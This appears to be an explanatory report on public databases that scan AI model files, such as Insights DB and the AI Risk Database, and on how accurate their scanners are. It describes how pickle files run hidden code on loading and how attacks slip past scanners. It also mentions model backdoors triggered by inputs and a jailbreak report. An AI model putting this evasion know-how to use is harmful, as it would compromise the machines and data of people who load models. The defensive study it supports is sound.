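# Public databases of AI model security reports and their use in enterprise risk assessment

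## Background: model files, scanners and public reports

Public databases of AI model security reports are websites that list trained AI models and report whether each model's files contain a security threat. They cover models that anyone can download, mostly from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where people publish and download models). Hugging Face hosts more than 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). A company that wants to use one of them can inspect the files itself or look up the model in a database and read its verdict, such as Safe, Suspicious or Unsafe.

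Whether looking up a verdict is a sound way to decide depends on how accurate the verdicts are, what share of models, file formats and kinds of threat the database can assess, and whether anyone updates the verdicts as models change and new attacks appear. Many of the published figures come from firms that sell scanners or from researchers who tested their own tools, so the source of a figure matters nearly as much as its size.

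### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculation that uses them. A developer shares a model by writing it to a file, which is called serialization. Someone else can then use the model by rebuilding it in memory from that file, which is called deserialization or loading. Some file formats hold only data, while others hold instructions for rebuilding the model. A computer that loads a file with instructions runs them, including any that an attacker has added.

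Security researchers call the result arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker's program runs on the victim's machine with whatever access the victim has. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that now runs one of the databases, lists the possible consequences in its guide *Understanding Model Threats*. The attacker can steal the passwords and keys to a company's code and cloud accounts, copy its data and other models, or use the stolen keys to overwrite models that the company already trusts.

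The best-known dangerous format is pickle, Python's built-in serialization format and the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a sequence of small instructions, which Python executes in order when it loads the file. Most are innocuous, such as "put this text in memory" or "stop", but one type imports a function from a Python module on the machine, and another calls that function. A pickle can run any code an attacker writes, even though it can only name functions that already exist, because Python's built-in exec function runs any text it receives as program code.

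The same guide gives a harmless example in which a file holds one sentence that a friend wants to share. Somebody adds an instruction that prints a taunt on the screen. When the recipient loads the file with the ordinary command, the taunt appears, and then the friend's sentence arrives intact. If the added instruction had copied passwords to a remote server instead, the recipient would have seen only the sentence. In *pickle*, Python's official documentation of the module, Kerr and Warsaw state that it "is not secure" and tell readers to load only data they trust.

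Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, stores only the numerical weights, so it cannot hold an instruction like the one that printed the taunt. Loading the file only copies numbers into memory. Hugging Face and Palo Alto Networks both recommend keeping pickle files out of production systems and using safetensors instead. Users have been slow to follow this advice. *DITTO* (2026), a paper that introduces a new pickle scanner, reports finding thousands of pickle-based models in 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created within the past year.

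A weights-only file does not remove the whole problem either. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user still needs code that defines the model's structure, and code from an unverified source carries the same risk.

Several formats between pickle and safetensors are harder to classify. JFrog (2025), a software company that sells a model scanner, sorts them by when hostile content can take effect, while Digregorio and colleagues sort them by what the file contains.

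| Format | What the file holds | When hostile content can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives (PyTorch, Joblib, Dill) | Instructions that rebuild the model | On loading |
| Keras and TensorFlow files | Weights and a description of the model, sometimes with embedded Python code | On loading or during prediction |
| GGUF, common for language models on personal computers | Weights and settings | During prediction |
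| ONNX | Weights and a calculation built from a limited set of operations | During prediction, through a tampered calculation that returns the attacker's answers |
| Safetensors | Weights only | Not by design |

The Keras row shows why a file's format alone doesn't establish whether the file is safe to load. A modern Keras file describes the model in JSON, a plain text data format that executes nothing by itself, but the program that loads the file turns that description into working Python objects. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown ways to run code by abusing the loading features of Keras and of Skops, another format that its developers promote as secure. When they reported one of the flaws, Google's security team replied that "models are code" and that loading an untrusted model is like running an untrusted program.

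### Static scanners and runtime analysis

A static scanner inspects a model file without running it. Hugging Face's import scan, a simple example, uses a standard Python module to list the instructions in a pickle file, then picks out every function the file would import. The website displays the names of these functions and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face also runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program, on every uploaded file, but ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. The company calls the import scan "not 100% foolproof", and its staff maintain the lists of safe and unsafe imports only on a best-effort basis.

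Such a scan is unreliable because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. JFrog describes a harmless image-recognition model that other scanners marked Unsafe because it contained getattr, although the model used it only to fetch its own prediction function. An attacker could use getattr to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands. Blocking every file that contains the name therefore stops many legitimate models, but allowing it lets some attacks through.

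More elaborate static scanners also analyse the code they find to determine whether it is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes one that does this for code that will run automatically when a model is loaded. This analysis matters because code inside a model file is not always hostile, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes. For example, Keras lets developers wrap any Python expression in a Lambda layer, and many ordinary models contain one.

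In runtime analysis, an analyst or automated system loads the model on an isolated machine and records which programs it starts, which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Disguising the code helps an attacker less here, because the record shows what the code does rather than the names it uses. JFrog describes a model, zpbrent/transfo-xl, whose imports looked unremarkable and which was labeled safe. When loaded, it fetched a second, malicious model from the same hub. An isolated test run with network access would have recorded that download.

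Behavioural analysis has to execute code that may be hostile, so the isolation must hold, and a short test will miss an attack that waits for a particular date or input. Digregorio and colleagues suggest it as a way to overcome the limits of static checks, which in their view, like antivirus software, recognise only threats that somebody has already described. They would treat any scanner as only a first line of defence.

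### How to measure a scanner's errors

Suppose a company scans ten models, two malicious and eight harmless. The base rate, the share of scanned models that are malicious, is two in ten. The scanner flags one malicious model and two harmless ones. The two harmless models it flags are false positives, and the malicious model it does not flag is a false negative. Precision, the share of flagged models that are malicious, is one in three. Recall, the share of malicious models that the scanner flags, is one in two.

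Malicious models are far rarer than two in ten on a public hub, so a warning there is less likely to be right. If the same scanner checks the same two malicious models among 8,000 harmless ones instead of eight, its recall stays at one in two. It still flags a quarter of the harmless models, but that now produces 2,000 false alarms, so precision falls to one correct warning in 2,001.

A Safe label needs the same care. In the larger example, 6,001 models pass the scan and 6,000 of them are harmless, so a Safe verdict is almost always correct. Yet the scanner misses half of the attacks, and a database that marked every model Safe without scanning any would be right about 8,000 of the 8,002 models. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its Safe labels are correct even if its scanner is very poor. Recall has to be measured on models already known to be malicious or harmless, and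 precision is hard to interpret without the base rate.

### The databases since 2023

Robust Intelligence, a company that sold software for testing AI systems, opened the AI Risk Database on 29 March 2023. According to the company's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023), the database began with test results for over 170,000 models from Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. Users could search for an exact version of a model and see what an automatic scan had found in its files. They could also see scores for the model's behavior, such as whether an image classifier still gave the right answer after a change of contrast. The database presented both scan findings and scores under the heading of risk, although the scores measure the quality of predictions and do not show whether a file runs hostile code.

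Early scans of model files illustrate the base-rate problem. Robust Intelligence found dozens of repositories whose files referred to unsafe or vulnerable functions, including one that runs operating-system commands. All the uses of unsafe functions it had found by then appeared to be benign or for demonstration or research, and some of the demonstrations were the company's own.

By 9 August 2023 the database had grown to over 260,000 models and Robust Intelligence had partnered with MITRE (Robust Intelligence, 2023). MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) released an open-source version of the database on the code-sharing site GitHub and planned to host it alongside the ATLAS tools in the long term. Researchers at Indiana University were adding a tool that scans the source code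 behind a model for publicly known flaws.

Protect AI, which sold a scanner named Guardian, launched Insights DB in October 2024 as part of a partnership with Hugging Face that was to provide scans for over one million models. Guardian scans the files in Hugging Face's public repositories, and Hugging Face shows alerts beside them. Insights DB holds the fuller reports. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025).

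Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, and Insights DB now has a Palo Alto Networks address and the branding of that company's product, Prisma AIRS. The entry for one public test repository appears at both the old address (Protect AI, *ScanMe / Models*) and the new one (Palo Alto Networks, *ScanMe / Models*). Both pages show the same five findings and the same scan date, 12 November 2024, but the newer page uses a milder term for one finding, "unsafe operator execution" instead of "arbitrary code execution". For this entry, at least, the new owner republished an existing result without scanning the files again.

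Two more sources of public reports appeared in 2025. On 4 March JFrog announced that it would scan all models on Hugging Face, and opened Model Threats, a website that explains the threats in each file format and why JFrog's scanner dismissed a given warning. On 23 October VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the results of many antivirus programs, announced that its findings would appear on Hugging Face's file pages, with links to its public reports.

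Scanning and public reporting centre on Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues compared five model hubs and found documented scanning only there. The other four were Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, which runs code directly from the repositories that its users name. A company that takes models from those four has much less public security information to look up.

### Scan results, researchers' reports and vulnerability lists

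Most of Insights DB consists of automatic scan results. Only a program can examine millions of files, but it finds only what its developers have programmed it to recognise. A researcher's report describes a problem that a person has discovered, ideally in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Anyone with a GitHub account could file such a report in the AI Risk Database, and other users voted on its quality. Protect AI collects reports through huntr, a programme that pays researchers for new findings and had more than 15,000 members when Insights DB opened. These reports are necessarily far fewer than the scans, but they are valuable because they can describe attacks for which no scanner yet has a rule. Protect AI uses them to write new rules for Guardian. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* also invites users to dispute verdicts they think are wrong.

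General vulnerability lists are older and record flaws in software products instead. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public numbering system with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. Each record has an ID number, a description and at least one public reference. MITRE launched the list in 1999. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) includes every CVE record and adds details. The US standards institute NIST launched it in 2005, according to the CVE Program's *CVE and NVD Relationship*, though NIST's *General Information* traces it to a 1999 forerunner.

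Vulnerability lists and model databases provide different information, as one of the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras shows. The flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-1550, causes certain versions of Keras to run hostile code hidden in a model file. Companies can fix it by installing version 3.9 or later. The CVE record does not list which models on Hugging Face contain such code. To find those, a company needs a scan of the files, and Protect AI extended Guardian to detect models that exploit this flaw. Palo Alto Networks, which sells an alternative, says that many threats specific to AI models typically do not appear in the NVD. This is because the NVD catalogues the weaknesses that attacks exploit, and a model containing hostile code is itself an attack.

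The NVD also no longer aims to analyse every CVE. Its analysis adds a severity score and a list of affected products, which security teams use to decide what to repair first. NIST dropped that goal on 15 April 2026 because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff had not kept pace even in a record year, when they completed nearly 42,000 entries (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises entries that meet set criteria and lists the rest without scheduling them for analysis.

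The number of new CVEs has grown since then. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams can no longer set priorities by severity scores alone, and also need to know whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how exposed their own systems are. A company that looks up software for loading AI models may now find an NVD entry with no analysis from NIST, and have to set the priority itself.

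## What a security report contains

A security report in Insights DB, the database that Protect AI built and Palo Alto Networks now runs, is a short scan record for one version of a model. It consists of a few labels and codes. A separate knowledge base of articles explains what each code means.

### The fields of an Insights DB record

Each record begins with the model's name in Hugging Face's format, which puts the owner's account first (as in jameslahm / yoloe), followed by the date and time of the last scan. Palo Alto Networks classifies the models in the database as Safe, Suspicious or Unsafe, and each record sorts its findings into three groups. Deserialization threats involve code that runs when somebody loads the model. Backdoor threats are hidden changes to the model's calculation that can make it return an answer chosen by the attacker when the input contains a certain trigger.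 Runtime threats, as Palo Alto Networks defines them, involve code that runs when somebody uses the model, for example to make a prediction. A static scanner can report a runtime threat because "runtime" refers to when the attack happens, not how it is detected.

For each finding, the record gives a threat code such as PAIT-PYTCH-100, a one-line description and a result, either Suspicious or Unsafe.

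The version is easy to overlook because it appears in the record's web address. Hugging Face saves each change to a repository as a commit and gives it a long identifier called a hash. The address of one yoloe record contains such a hash, and Hugging Face's *yoloe / yoloe-11l-seg-pf.pt* displays the hash's first seven characters, 10fe0b3, beside a 67 MB model file. A company can compare the two to check that the record and the file it downloaded belong to the same version.

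A separate tab lists a model's versions with their commit messages, authors and scan dates. Protect AI's report on *jameslahm / yoloe* lists ten versions. Six have scan dates between 11 March and 26 June 2025, and the four oldest are marked "Never scanned". The heading above the list also reads "Never Scanned", probably because the page's address pointed to one of those four. A visitor who read only the heading would conclude that nobody had scanned the model.

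Records also include a "Report your finding" option for users who have found a new threat, which leads to the huntr programme. The documentation from Palo Alto Networks describes another option, "Report an incorrect threat", for users who disagree with a result. No field shows whether anyone has disputed a finding or whether staff have reviewed it.

### Threat codes and the knowledge base

Every threat code begins with PAIT, followed by letters for the file format or the technique, and then a number. In the published codes, numbers in the 100s belong to deserialization threats, those in the 200s to backdoors and those in the 300s to runtime threats. Protect AI added at least four codes between October 2024 and April 2025, including the ones for archives, llamafiles and TensorFlow backdoors in this selection:

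| Code | What the scanner reports | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| PAIT-PKL-100 | Arbitrary code in a pickle file | On loading |
| PAIT-PYTCH-100 | Arbitrary code in a PyTorch file | On loading |
| PAIT-ARV-100 | An archive that can write to the computer's file system | On loading |
| PAIT-EXDIR-101 | Suspicious instructions in a model's configuration data | On loading |
| PAIT-TF-200 | A backdoor in the calculation of a TensorFlow model | During prediction |
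| PAIT-TF-301 | An unsafe operation in a TensorFlow model | During prediction |
| PAIT-LMAFL-300 | Malicious code in a llamafile, which packs a language model and the program that runs it into one file | During prediction |
| PAIT-TMT-300 | A threat in another model that this one loads | When the main model loads |

The last digit of a finding's code does not reliably indicate severity. For pickle and PyTorch files, 100 means Unsafe and 101 means Suspicious. For Keras files, the order is reversed. PAIT-KERAS-100 is Suspicious and means that a Lambda layer could run code, while PAIT-KERAS-101 is Unsafe and means that the scanner detected arbitrary code in the layer. A company that wants to automatically block models with certain findings has to list the codes one by one.

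The groups are not a reliable guide to when a threat occurs either, so a file with a runtime code may still be unsafe to load. Palo Alto Networks files PAIT-TMT-300 under runtime threats, but explains that software libraries fetch the other model as soon as the main one loads. The runtime group also includes PAIT-TCHST-301, which covers the PyTorch format TorchScript. Its title refers to load time, but its description covers code that runs when the model is executed.

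Each code links to an entry in the knowledge base. PAIT-PKL-100 applies to models that use pickle and contain "potentially malicious code" that will run on loading, according to the overview that opens its entry. In the next section, on impact, Palo Alto Networks warns that an attacker could steal keys and data, overwrite trusted models, or change how a company's models behave, which could make fraud possible.

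The remediation section recommends a different format, such as safetensors, if one is available. Otherwise the user should tell the model's creator about the failed scan and can send a link to the record. The creator should then describe the fix in the release notes. The entry includes no steps for a company that has already loaded the model, such as replacing the passwords and keys the machine could reach.

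Every model with the same threat code gets the same entry, whether its hidden code steals passwords or prints a harmless message. The list of impacts describes what an attacker could do with this type of threat, not what the hidden code in a particular file would do, so a risk officer who copies the list into an assessment is recording a worst case.

PAIT-PKL-101 also applies to pickle files with code that runs on loading, but the scanner has found only a suspicious operator, and the code has "not been conclusively determined to be malicious". Palo Alto Networks still lists the same impacts and changes only the advice to the model's provider, who may either correct the problem or explain why the operator is legitimate. For a company assessing a Suspicious model, that explanation is worth requesting because a reviewer can compare it with the code.

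The two entries differ slightly on what an Unsafe result means. The PAIT-PKL-101 entry implies that PAIT-PKL-100 is reserved for conclusively malicious code, but PAIT-PKL-100's own overview calls the code only potentially malicious. Protect AI wrote in 2025 that it treated arbitrary code execution as inherently unsafe "regardless of intent". An Unsafe result from this scanner therefore does not prove that anyone meant harm, and vendors disagree about whether the label should require such proof.

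Some entries are useful because they cover files that a reviewer might ignore. PAIT-EXDIR-101 concerns Hydra, a framework that reads a configuration file and runs whichever Python functions the file names. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of Apple's ml-flextok, which uses Hydra and stores its weights in safetensors. An attacker could add an instruction to the configuration data that accompanies those weights. A reviewer who sees a safetensors file in a repository still has to find out how the software loads the accompanying data.

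PAIT-TMT-300 covers models that depend on other models. A file in the repository, such as adapter_config.json, can name a second model, which the library then loads without asking the user. An attacker can publish a harmless second model, wait until people rely on it, and then add hostile code. The main model's files and version hash stay the same, so an earlier Safe record for that version would no longer describe what happens when a company loads it.

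### Three records

ScanMe/Models, a public test repository, has findings in four file formats. Its record of 12 November 2024 lists PAIT-PKL-100, PAIT-PYTCH-100, PAIT-TF-301 and both Keras codes. PAIT-KERAS-100 is rated Suspicious and the other four are rated Unsafe. The older copy from Palo Alto Networks' database also has an overall label, Unsafe, so a repository's overall label appears to match its worst result. According to Palo Alto Networks, a scan of another version produced a sixth finding, suspicious code in a PyTorch model.

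A risk officer learns from this record that nobody should load the whole repository on a company machine. The TensorFlow finding also affects how to test it, because the operations involved run during prediction and an isolated test that only loaded the model would miss them. An attacker can use ordinary TensorFlow operations such as ReadFile and WriteFile to read confidential files or overwrite system files, and Palo Alto Networks notes that the model's performance need not suffer.

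However, the record does not link any finding to a file. ScanMe/Models also contains the harmless getattr model that JFrog examined, in a file named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl (FP stands for false positive). A company that wanted only this file could not tell from the record whether any of the findings applied to it.

Palo Alto Networks' *jameslahm / yoloe*, the record for an image-recognition model, is shorter. It lists one finding, PAIT-PYTCH-100, from the morning of 11 March 2025, with the result Unsafe. The risk officer learns that loading at least one PyTorch file in that version may run arbitrary code. This could be a false alarm, since JFrog's harmless getattr example came from the same YOLO family of models, but the record does not identify the file or the code, so nobody can judge from it whether the warning is right.

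Later records of yoloe show that a verdict applies to a specific version and date. Palo Alto Networks reports the same Unsafe finding for another scan on the afternoon of 11 March. For 31 March and 26 June, it instead lists two milder findings, PAIT-PKL-101 and PAIT-PYTCH-101, both rated Suspicious. The version scanned on 31 March has the commit message "Update license", which suggests that this change did not alter the model files.

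The change in verdict has two likely explanations. The owner uploaded files more than once around 11 March, so the files may have changed after the Unsafe scans. Or Protect AI may have changed its rules, since it reported in April that its PyTorch and pickle scanners had begun to analyse code in more depth. A company can investigate this on Hugging Face, which publishes a SHA256 value (a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) for large files. If every model file has the same value in both versions, the files did not change and the new verdict came from a change in the scanner.

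The same owner also offers a YOLOE model in safetensors. Protect AI's *jameslahm / yoloe-v8m-seg* marks it Safe as of 15 March 2025 and lists its four files: the weights, a configuration file, a readme and a repository settings file. If this model suits the company's purpose, choosing it would follow the knowledge base's first recommendation and avoid the argument over the PyTorch files.

The last of the three records, Protect AI's *enguard / tiny-guard-nvidia-content-safety-prompt-minishlab_potion_base_32m*, is labeled Safe. It covers what appears from its name to be a small model for screening prompts. The record gives a scan time shortly before midnight on 29 October 2025 and lists no threats in any of the three groups. It does not list the checks that the scanner ran, so a risk officer cannot tell whether an empty group means that the scanner looked for such threats and found none, or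 that it had no check for them in this kind of file.

An empty backdoor heading for a PyTorch model may mean that the scanner did not check for backdoors. Protect AI wrote in its April 2025 update that it had extended its backdoor detection beyond ONNX to further formats, but it named only TensorFlow. The text of some records also contains no overall label. Palo Alto Networks' record for *haihp02 / test_123123* has a scan date and three empty groups but does not include the word "Safe". A company that collects verdicts with a program should record such an entry as unknown instead of treating the empty groups as a pass.

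### What the other databases publish

The AI Risk Database, which Robust Intelligence opened in 2023, scored each model on security, fairness and operational risk. The company calculated these scores by comparing a model's test results with those of other models, so a model could get a respectable score despite a high failure rate. For example, half of the image classifiers tested failed 38% of checks with simple changes such as a flipped image, so a model in the middle of the ranking could still fail more than a third of them. The company tested only models whose authors had named a dataset that it could find.

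The database also listed the files in each version and tracked files that appeared in several repositories. If a malicious file was discovered, a company could use such a list, called a software bill of materials, to look for the same file in other models it uses. Users could search the file findings for a particular function, such as os.system, which runs operating-system commands.

The record also included reports from users. MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database* displays five of them with the reporter's name, the affected model and the number of votes. The report with the most votes, five, describes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its restrictions) in Falcon-40b-instruct. Indiana University submitted the other four, which describe vulnerabilities in linked source code and have one vote in total. So few votes indicate almost nothing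 about a report's quality.

JFrog publishes less about each model but more about how to judge a finding. JFrog's *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories* lists 13 threat codes and explains each one, including whether the threat takes effect when the model is loaded or during prediction. The nearest equivalent to PAIT-PYTCH-100 is PYTORCH-MALCODE. JFrog's *PyTorch model with embedded malicious code* argues that although model authors often supply setup code, they very rarely put it inside the pickle data, so code found there is probably malicious.

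The entry then explains how to check the finding. A PyTorch file is a ZIP archive, so the reviewer first extracts the pickle file, data.pkl, from it. A tool called Fickling translates the pickle instructions into readable Python without loading the model, and the reviewer examines the result for hostile commands. For findings that involve getattr, JFrog's *PyTorch model using getattr maliciously* advises the reviewer to find out which object and attribute the code requests, and whether the source is trustworthy.

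A single line of evidence can show whether a flagged model is dangerous when its label does not. For the harmless file in ScanMe/Models, JFrog prints the call that triggered the warning, its line number and the type of check. The call uses getattr to fetch a function named "forward", so a reader can see that it is routine. Other scanners had marked another model, MustEr/vgg16_light, only as Suspicious, but JFrog's evidence shows a command that opens the Windows calculator. The command does no damage, but it proves that the model can run programs on the user's machine. JFrog sells a competing scanner and chose both examples, though readers can assess the printed code for themselves. The full decompiled code is available only on JFrog's own platform, not on Hugging Face.

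VirusTotal's results cover individual files. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), the companies' announcement of the integration, explains that Hugging Face calculates a file's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file, the page displays the result, including the number of detections and any links to known attack campaigns.

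Hugging Face looks up a file's hash in VirusTotal and does not send the file, although the announcement calls this continuous scanning. A file that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal has no result to retrieve, and changing one byte of a known malicious file changes its hash. The lookup therefore works best for exact copies of files that VirusTotal already has. VirusTotal said in October 2025 that it was adding specialised model scanners, including picklescan and ModelScan, which should make its analyses more informative for the model files it has.

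VirusTotal's detection counts also need interpretation. Google Threat Intelligence, a Google service that incorporates VirusTotal, issues no verdict of its own, according to its documentation, *False Positive Contacts*. The documentation warns that five detections out of 60 do not necessarily make a file bad, and that "0/60 doesn't always mean good". Users who disagree with a detection have to contact the vendor responsible for it.

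| | Insights DB | AI Risk Database | JFrog | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of an entry | One version of a repository | One version of a model | A model file and its threat type | One file, identified by its hash |
| Form of the result | Safe, Suspicious or Unsafe | Scores relative to other models, and file findings | A confirmed or dismissed threat | Number of vendors that detect a threat |
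| Explanation | General entry for each threat code | Written reports | Legitimate uses, steps for checking, and some evidence | Related files and attack campaigns |
| Users' part | Report threats or dispute findings | Submit reports and vote | Check the file with the published steps | Dispute a detection with its vendor |

The databases share no numbering system comparable to CVE. A company that uses both Insights DB and JFrog has to work out for itself which codes describe the same threat.

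### What the records omit

The public records in Insights DB omit scan details that Palo Alto Networks gives to customers of its scanner, which it sells as part of Prisma AIRS. According to the company's documentation for connecting the scanner to other security tools, these details include the scanner's version, the file formats it detected, the number of files it scanned and skipped, and any error that stopped the scan.

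Without the scanner version, old and new verdicts are hard to compare, as the change in yoloe's label shows. A Safe label is also weaker without a count of skipped files, since a reader cannot tell whether the scanner examined the whole repository. Public records contain only findings, while customers also see whether each rule passed, failed or ended in an error. Hugging Face's own antivirus labels also leave the scan's status unclear. According to *Malware Scanning*, a file without a label may be waiting for a scan, may be undergoing one or may have caused an error.

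For anyone trying to check a warning, the most serious omission is the evidence. For each problem, paying customers receive the file's path and hash, the Python module and the operator involved. The public record gives only the general description that belongs to the code. Its list of files is little help. Protect AI's *Ultralytics / YOLO11*, for example, is labelled Unsafe and names eight PyTorch files without indicating which of them the scanner flagged, so a reviewer would have to unpack and inspect all eight to find the reason.

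A scanner's documentation may not make clear whether it supports a given format. JFrog lists nine model types that its scanner covers, including PyTorch, H5 and GGUF, but not ONNX. But its public threat codes include one for ONNX backdoors, and its 2025 announcement says it tries to detect attacks in ONNX and other formats. A company that uses ONNX models would need to ask JFrog which description is current before relying on a clean result.

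None of these databases estimates how likely an attack is to succeed in a particular company. Even the detailed results for Prisma AIRS customers omit this; they report whether a model passed the customer's rules and whether the software allowed or blocked it. The likelihood depends on facts an outside scanner cannot observe, such as whether an employee has already loaded the file and which passwords, data and other models the employee's machine could reach.

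## Tests of scanners on labelled models

The public records rarely contain enough evidence for a reader to check a verdict, but researchers can test the scanners. They run several scanners on models known to be malicious or harmless and count the errors. Most recent tests draw on the same collection of models, named after PickleBall, the tool it was built to evaluate.

### The PickleBall set

In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 336 pickle-based models, 252 benign and 84 malicious. To find the benign ones, they searched Hugging Face for the most downloaded pickle models whose documentation told users to load them with a particular library. They reviewed the top 400 by hand and chose 16 libraries, then gathered models for those libraries, keeping to models with at least 100 downloads a month. Some of these could have been malicious, so they checked existing scanner warnings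 and investigated unexpected functions.

A few kinds of model make up much of the benign half. Sentence Transformers, a library for comparing texts, accounts for 76 of the 252 models, and two versions of the YOLO image-recognition software account for another 63. A scanner that mishandles YOLO models will score badly on this set even if it handles most other models well.

Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from two earlier projects that had scanned Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two themselves to get past existing scanners. The malicious files hide code that does things such as reading sensitive data or giving an attacker remote control of the machine. Since scanners had already found nearly all of them, the set mainly tests whether a tool recognises known attacks. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues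 (2026) write that several tools miss few or none of the malicious files because the attacks had been public for some time and developers had updated their lists to include them.

At least one label is wrong. Three later teams examined a text-classification model labelled malicious and found no hostile code in it. PickleBall had blocked the model because its rules did not cover the library involved, and the original study counted the block as a success.

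### Results from November 2026

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used the PickleBall set to compare their own runtime tool, ModelShield, with six others. Four of those appear here beside it:

| Tool | Method | True positives (of 84 malicious) | False positives (of 252 benign) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static scanner | 79 | 16 | 83% | 94% |
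| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 | 16 | 82% | 89% |
| ModelAudit | Static scanner | 82 | 91 | 47% | 98% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 51 | 62% | 100% |
| ModelShield | Runtime analysis | 47 | 0 | 100% | 56% |

Hugging Face uses the open-source program PickleScan to produce its own pickle labels, and ModelScan is a free scanner from Protect AI. Both rely on lists of dangerous functions. Ali and Case trace all 16 of each tool's false positives to getattr, which also caused the false alarm in ScanMe/Models. ModelAudit misses only two malicious files, but it flags more than a third of the benign models.

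PickleBall analyses a library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model of that type needs, then blocks all other functions when someone loads a file. Because it blocks functions instead of issuing warnings, a false positive means that a harmless model does not work. The YOLO libraries account for 44 of the 51 failures.

These precision figures would be much lower on a public hub, because a quarter of the PickleBall set is malicious. If one model in 1,000 were malicious and PickleScan kept the same error rates, it would raise about 67 false alarms for every attack it caught.

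A scanner's score also depends on its version and how the testers ran it. In Ali and Case's test, another static scanner, Fickling, caught two of the 84 malicious files and flagged every benign model. They report that it could not read PyTorch's archive files and crashed on some instructions. Digregorio and colleagues tested an earlier version on almost the same files. It caught every malicious model and flagged 96 of 254 benign ones. They mention that Fickling can also enforce its checks while a model loads, so the two teams may have used different modes.

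### Why PickleScan's false-alarm rates differ

*DITTO*, the October 2026 study of a new pickle scanner, used a larger benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The benchmark contains the whole PickleBall set, with the mislabelled model reclassified as benign. The researchers added 706 benign models from Hugging Face and nine attack files they built themselves.

| Scanner | Models it could scan (of 1,051) | Benign models flagged | Malicious models missed |
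|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages leave out every model that a scanner failed to process, which makes ModelScan in particular look better than it is. It wrongly passed seven malicious models and, judging by the published rates, could not scan another nine. A company that treated "no result" as Safe would have accepted 16 of the 92. PickleScan's perfect score also excludes seven of the attack files the researchers built, which none of the three older scanners could process.

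PickleScan raised 177 false alarms on the 706 added benign models alone, a rate of 25%. Ali and Case found 16 false alarms among 252 benign models, a rate of 6%.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of benign models. Of the 706 benign models, 685 were popular ones for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, so they may differ from the models it scans routinely. The other 21 were harmless models that Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had labelled Unsafe. They were therefore known false alarms, and PickleScan flagged all of them again. Without them, the rate is still 23%.

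A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on which libraries the models in the sample come from. PyTorch has a restricted loader that accepts only functions on a fixed list. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it loaded all 76 Sentence Transformers models and none of the 63 YOLO models. A scanner that flags any function outside such a list will therefore look far more accurate on a sample of mostly Sentence Transformers models than on one of mostly YOLO models.

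However, the sample cannot explain the whole gap, because the DITTO benchmark also includes PickleBall's benign models. PickleScan's overall rate of 28.7% implies about 95 false alarms among them, but Ali and Case counted 16.

One possible cause is the scanner's version. Ali and Case used PickleScan 1.0.4, while *DITTO* used the latest version available at the time but doesn't give its number. Developers keep adding functions to their lists, so one version may flag a file that another passes.

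The two teams may also have counted different things as a warning. PickleScan reports both functions it lists as dangerous and functions it does not recognise. Ali and Case attribute some of its misses to functions that are not on its dangerous list, which suggests that they did not count reports of unrecognised functions. The DITTO study credits PickleScan with detecting two attacks because it reported an unknown function. PyTorch's restricted loader, which rejects anything it does not recognise, rejects 95 of the 252 benign models, about the number of false alarms implied by the DITTO results. A difference in counting therefore seems likely.

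A company that acts on Hugging Face's labels faces the same choice. Among 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories, the DITTO study found 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked "unsafe". Blocking files with either label would exclude about a third of them, while blocking only those marked "unsafe" would exclude about one in 400.

### Static against runtime analysis

DITTO is a static scanner, but it examines how a file uses a function instead of relying on the function's name. It simulates loading a pickle file without carrying out the risky operations, and records what the file would do with each unfamiliar function. A language model then reads the relevant part of this record and judges whether the behaviour is consistent with rebuilding a model normally.

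The three older scanners all flagged a harmless model from the Ultralytics/YOLO11 repository. DITTO's record showed that the file used getattr only to fetch part of its own detection code, and the language model classified it as benign. This suggests that the repository's Unsafe label in Insights DB could be a false alarm, although the two scans may have covered different versions.

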